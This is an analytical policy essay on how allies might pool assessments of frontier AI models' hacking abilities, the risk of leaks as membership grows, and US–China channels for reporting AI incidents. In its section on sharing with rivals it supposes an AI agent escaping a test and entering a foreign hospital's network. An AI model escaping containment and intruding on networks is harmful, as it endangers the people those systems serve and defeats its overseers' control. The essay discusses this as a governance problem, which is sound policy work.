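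Stanley-Lockman's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from agreements the Pentagon had already signed and proposes no new ones. Test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries let each side use the other's test sites and pay for each use. The Pentagon can also post staff to a partner's site. Stanley-Lockman thinks purpose-built joint sites might be technically better, but they require governments to coordinate and commit money. Renting existing sites can begin quickly and would show early whether allies are willing to exchange the data that tests need.

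Norway is one of the 11, so its defence ministry could rent an American test site, build a copy of the network that supplies its bases and bring its own staff. The ministry would still need permission to use the model, because the agreement covers only the site.

Stanley-Lockman was writing mainly about AI in military systems, before frontier models could hack. Her tools belong to defence ministries, so they would leave out AISI and most civilian cyber agencies, which now do much of the relevant work. She also points out that the main agreements under-represent allies in the Indo-Pacific. Neither Japan nor South Korea is among the 11.

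| Proposal | Who would share | What they would share | Through which body | New authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small circle (Zelikow and colleagues) | Britain and the United States, then selected allies | secret threat assessments, tests of dangerous models, countermeasures | civilian AI institutes with links to defence and intelligence agencies | relief from American export rules |
| Wider circles (Zelikow and colleagues) | hardware suppliers, other AI institutes, scientists, China | guidance, standards, scientific findings | a suppliers' group, meetings of institutes, a scientific panel | an agreement among suppliers |
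| British–American pair | two governments | test results, private test tasks | AISI and CAISI | none for unclassified work |
| Toolbox (Stanley-Lockman) | the Pentagon and partner defence ministries | test sites, methods, staff | existing defence agreements | none |

### The case for a standing assessment body

A standing assessment body might give a Danish minister and a NATO commander the same answer about what a new model means for them, which none of these arrangements would do. It could have 60 staff on loan from a dozen allies' AI institutes, civilian cyber agencies and military cyber commands. They would test each important model, compare the results with members' intelligence and incident reports, and write one assessment for civilian and military readers.

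NATO and the European Union already combine civilian and military intelligence work. NATO merged its two intelligence staffs into one division in 2017, and the EU's civilian and military analysts write joint assessments. Both organizations depend heavily on what national services choose to send them. An AI body would have one advantage over them, because its staff could produce some of their own evidence by testing models.

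The argument for such a body makes four claims, each only partly true: allies face the same models, none of them sees enough alone, joint work is faster than separate work, and members can keep one another's secrets.

Hackers can use Kimi K3 against a Danish port as easily as against a Canadian ministry, so the allies largely face the same threat. They do not have equal access to frontier models, however, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1, and creating a joint body would not oblige Anthropic to give that body access. A dozen governments would still have more bargaining power than one, particularly if they included the United States and some EU members. The allies also run different networks, so if the body found that a controller was unsafe, Denmark would still have to find out which of its waterworks used it.

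The claim that no ally sees enough on its own is common in writing on intelligence. CSIS's *The Case for Cooperation*, an essay on the British–American alliance, holds that no service can manage today's threats alone. The claim is hardest to defend for the United States, which has the leading AI companies, the NSA, CAISI and now a classified assessment of its own. An American official could fairly ask what a small ally such as Luxembourg would add. The best answer is that allies can provide evidence from victims, such as traces of the October attack on the European Commission, that might not appear in American records.

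Some members would contribute much less than others. Stanley-Lockman observed in 2021 that allies were putting fewer resources than the Pentagon into military digitalisation and that the gap was growing. Suppose a new test range costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten members. It is worth $10 million to the group, but any member that builds it alone loses $2 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to build it. Britain already pays for tests that others use. Liz Kendall, the British minister in charge of AISI, said after its evaluation of Mythos Preview that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from it, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

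Britain may be content with this, because it gains influence when other countries turn to it. A joint body could also discourage free riding by publishing its general conclusions but reserving the test tasks and detailed results for members that contribute. A small country could contribute two good analysts or timely incident reports instead of a test range.

### Whether joint work is faster

CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* recounts that AISI, working alone, published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week. AISI and CAISI took about as long to publish their joint evaluation of Kimi K3. The full report of the Network's third joint exercise came six months after its first results. That exercise was meant to improve methods, so comparing its speed with the others is unfair, but these cases provide no evidence that adding countries saves time.

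Joint work saves effort. CEPA finds that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments, and that the resulting projects have so far produced "a cacophony rather than solutions". If 12 countries each build a range like Zero Energy, they may end up with 12 similar ones, but if they divide the work, they could cover power stations, hospitals, ports and banks.

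Consensus would be the greater threat to speed. If all 12 governments had to approve every sentence, they would probably remove the probabilities first, because a minister may later have to answer for them. The body's director could instead sign the assessment and let members record disagreements. American intelligence agencies do this. In their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Many members of Congress never read the full document, so the dissent was of little use to them. A disagreement of that size should appear on the first page.

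A mistake by a joint body could also mislead every ally at once. AISI and CAISI found different lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. A single office would have published only one number. Allies would be wise to keep some separate testing, at least for the strongest models, even though they would lose part of the saving.

### How the risk of a leak grows

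The claim that members can keep secrets depends on how many there are. If each member leaks a given secret with probability *q* in a year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* members is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 2 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent for five members and 48 per cent for NATO's 32. The rate is illustrative because nobody outside the agencies has the data to measure it.

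Members don't all have to receive the same information, though. Suppose the body has found a software flaw in a certain make of router and has a working exploit for it. Some members could receive the full details, and others only the conclusion that the router is unsafe. If a leak of the exploit would do 100 units of harm, a leak of the conclusion alone might do 5.

| Who receives what | Chance that the exploit leaks in a year | Expected harm |
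|---|---|---|
| all 32 members receive the exploit | 48% | 48 |
| five receive the exploit, 27 the conclusion | 10% | 12 |
| one keeps the exploit, 31 receive the conclusion | 2% | 4 |

The chance of a leak is 48 per cent in every row. Tiers reduce the harm because most of the likely leaks no longer contain anything an attacker can use directly. The drawback is that 27 members have to replace or isolate their routers without being able to check the evidence.

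The risk of a leak depends as much on how long members hold a secret as on how many hold it. If *n* members hold it for *t* years, the exponent becomes *nt*, so 32 members who hold it for two months run about the same risk as five who hold it for a year (32 × 2/12 ≈ 5.3). A country can therefore tell many allies about a flaw that the manufacturer will patch in eight weeks, but not about a spy's identity, which must stay secret for decades.

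The formula implausibly treats Iceland and the United States as equally likely to leak. More than a million Americans hold top secret clearances. EternalBlue leaked from the NSA, and in 2023 an American airman, Jack Teixeira, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group. Keeping out small allies may therefore reduce the risk much less than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, which understates the risk if the members store everything on one shared computer system, because a single break-in would then expose all of it.

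A leak may also matter less if outsiders would soon have found the flaw anyway. If the chance of rediscovery is 5 per cent a month, outsiders have a 46 per cent chance of finding the flaw within a year even if nobody leaks it. Sharing it with five members raises the chance that outsiders learn of it in that time to 51 per cent, and sharing it with 32 raises the chance to 72 per cent.

Some officials fear that a body which pools offensive knowledge will spread the ability to attack. This worry is overdone for general knowledge of what frontier models can do, because anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities fairly soon. AISI found that recent open models trailed the frontier at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The worry is more justified for working exploits, which a thief could use the same day.

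The harmful models that Zelikow and colleagues want to build would be the most dangerous thing for allies to pool, because a thief would get something that no company sells and no laboratory has released. Their essay cites RAND research that found the highest level of security for such work "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance". Ordinary assessments don't need these models, and one or two laboratories with that level of security could do the work that does and send allies the results.

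There is a good case for a body that runs tests, collects incident reports and publishes conclusions, with a small inner group for unpatched flaws, but a weak one for a shared store of exploits. Members would struggle to tell whether one of them had copied an exploit for its own attacks, and NATO's members have already declined to share such tools with one another.

### Sharing with a rival

Many allied cyber agencies watch China more closely than any other adversary, so American dealings with it are a good test of how wide the circle can be. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial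 intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that the United States wanted to talk to China about monitoring AI-directed cyber attacks. It also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information. This might work against criminals, but a company in either country could hardly report hackers who work for its own government.

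Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi accepted a version of it at their talks in Washington that week. The White House announced a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two terms may mean the same thing. Even so, the two governments should agree on examples of incidents that would call for an alert.

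Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit between the United States and China ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days before the next summit, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

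The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. Bessent then told an interviewer that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If that covers cyber operations, it could restrict agents that choose their own route through foreign networks, but much depends on what counts as involvement, which Bessent's remark does not settle.

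A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. The United States and Russia set up a channel for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

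American officials may value the talks even if no alert comes. Former officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that the meetings give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend and to reveal little.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which subjects rivals can discuss safely. They identify four risks of joint safety research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides build. They examine four research areas and find that two, ways to verify claims about AI systems and shared protocols,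 may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

Their historical examples support the idea that hostile countries can still cooperate on narrow issues. In the early 1960s, they write, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

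Hacking tests fail this standard, because the tasks could help China train a model that is better at hacking and the results would show which American defences a model can beat. A protocol for reporting accidents passes more easily. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, American officials could send the time, the addresses the agent used and the instruction it had received. But Chinese officials would suspect that the accident was a cover story for a spying operation that had been caught.

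A simple verification method would help a little. Every day, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its agents' logs, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them. After the accident, it could give Chinese engineers the log of that one run to check against the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the log after the fingerprint was published, but not that the log was accurate to begin with, and sharing it might expose the model's methods.

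Others want the talks to go further, in ways that would not require anyone to share an exploit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, which would need both American and Chinese support.

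The channel with China is also awkward for allies. If an American AI agent escaped into a Chinese network and a German one on the same day, the United States would have an agreed channel for telling China, while Germany would have to rely on ordinary contacts between cyber agencies. Those contacts are far better than anything the United States has with China, but no published agreement sets out which AI incidents Germany should expect to hear about.
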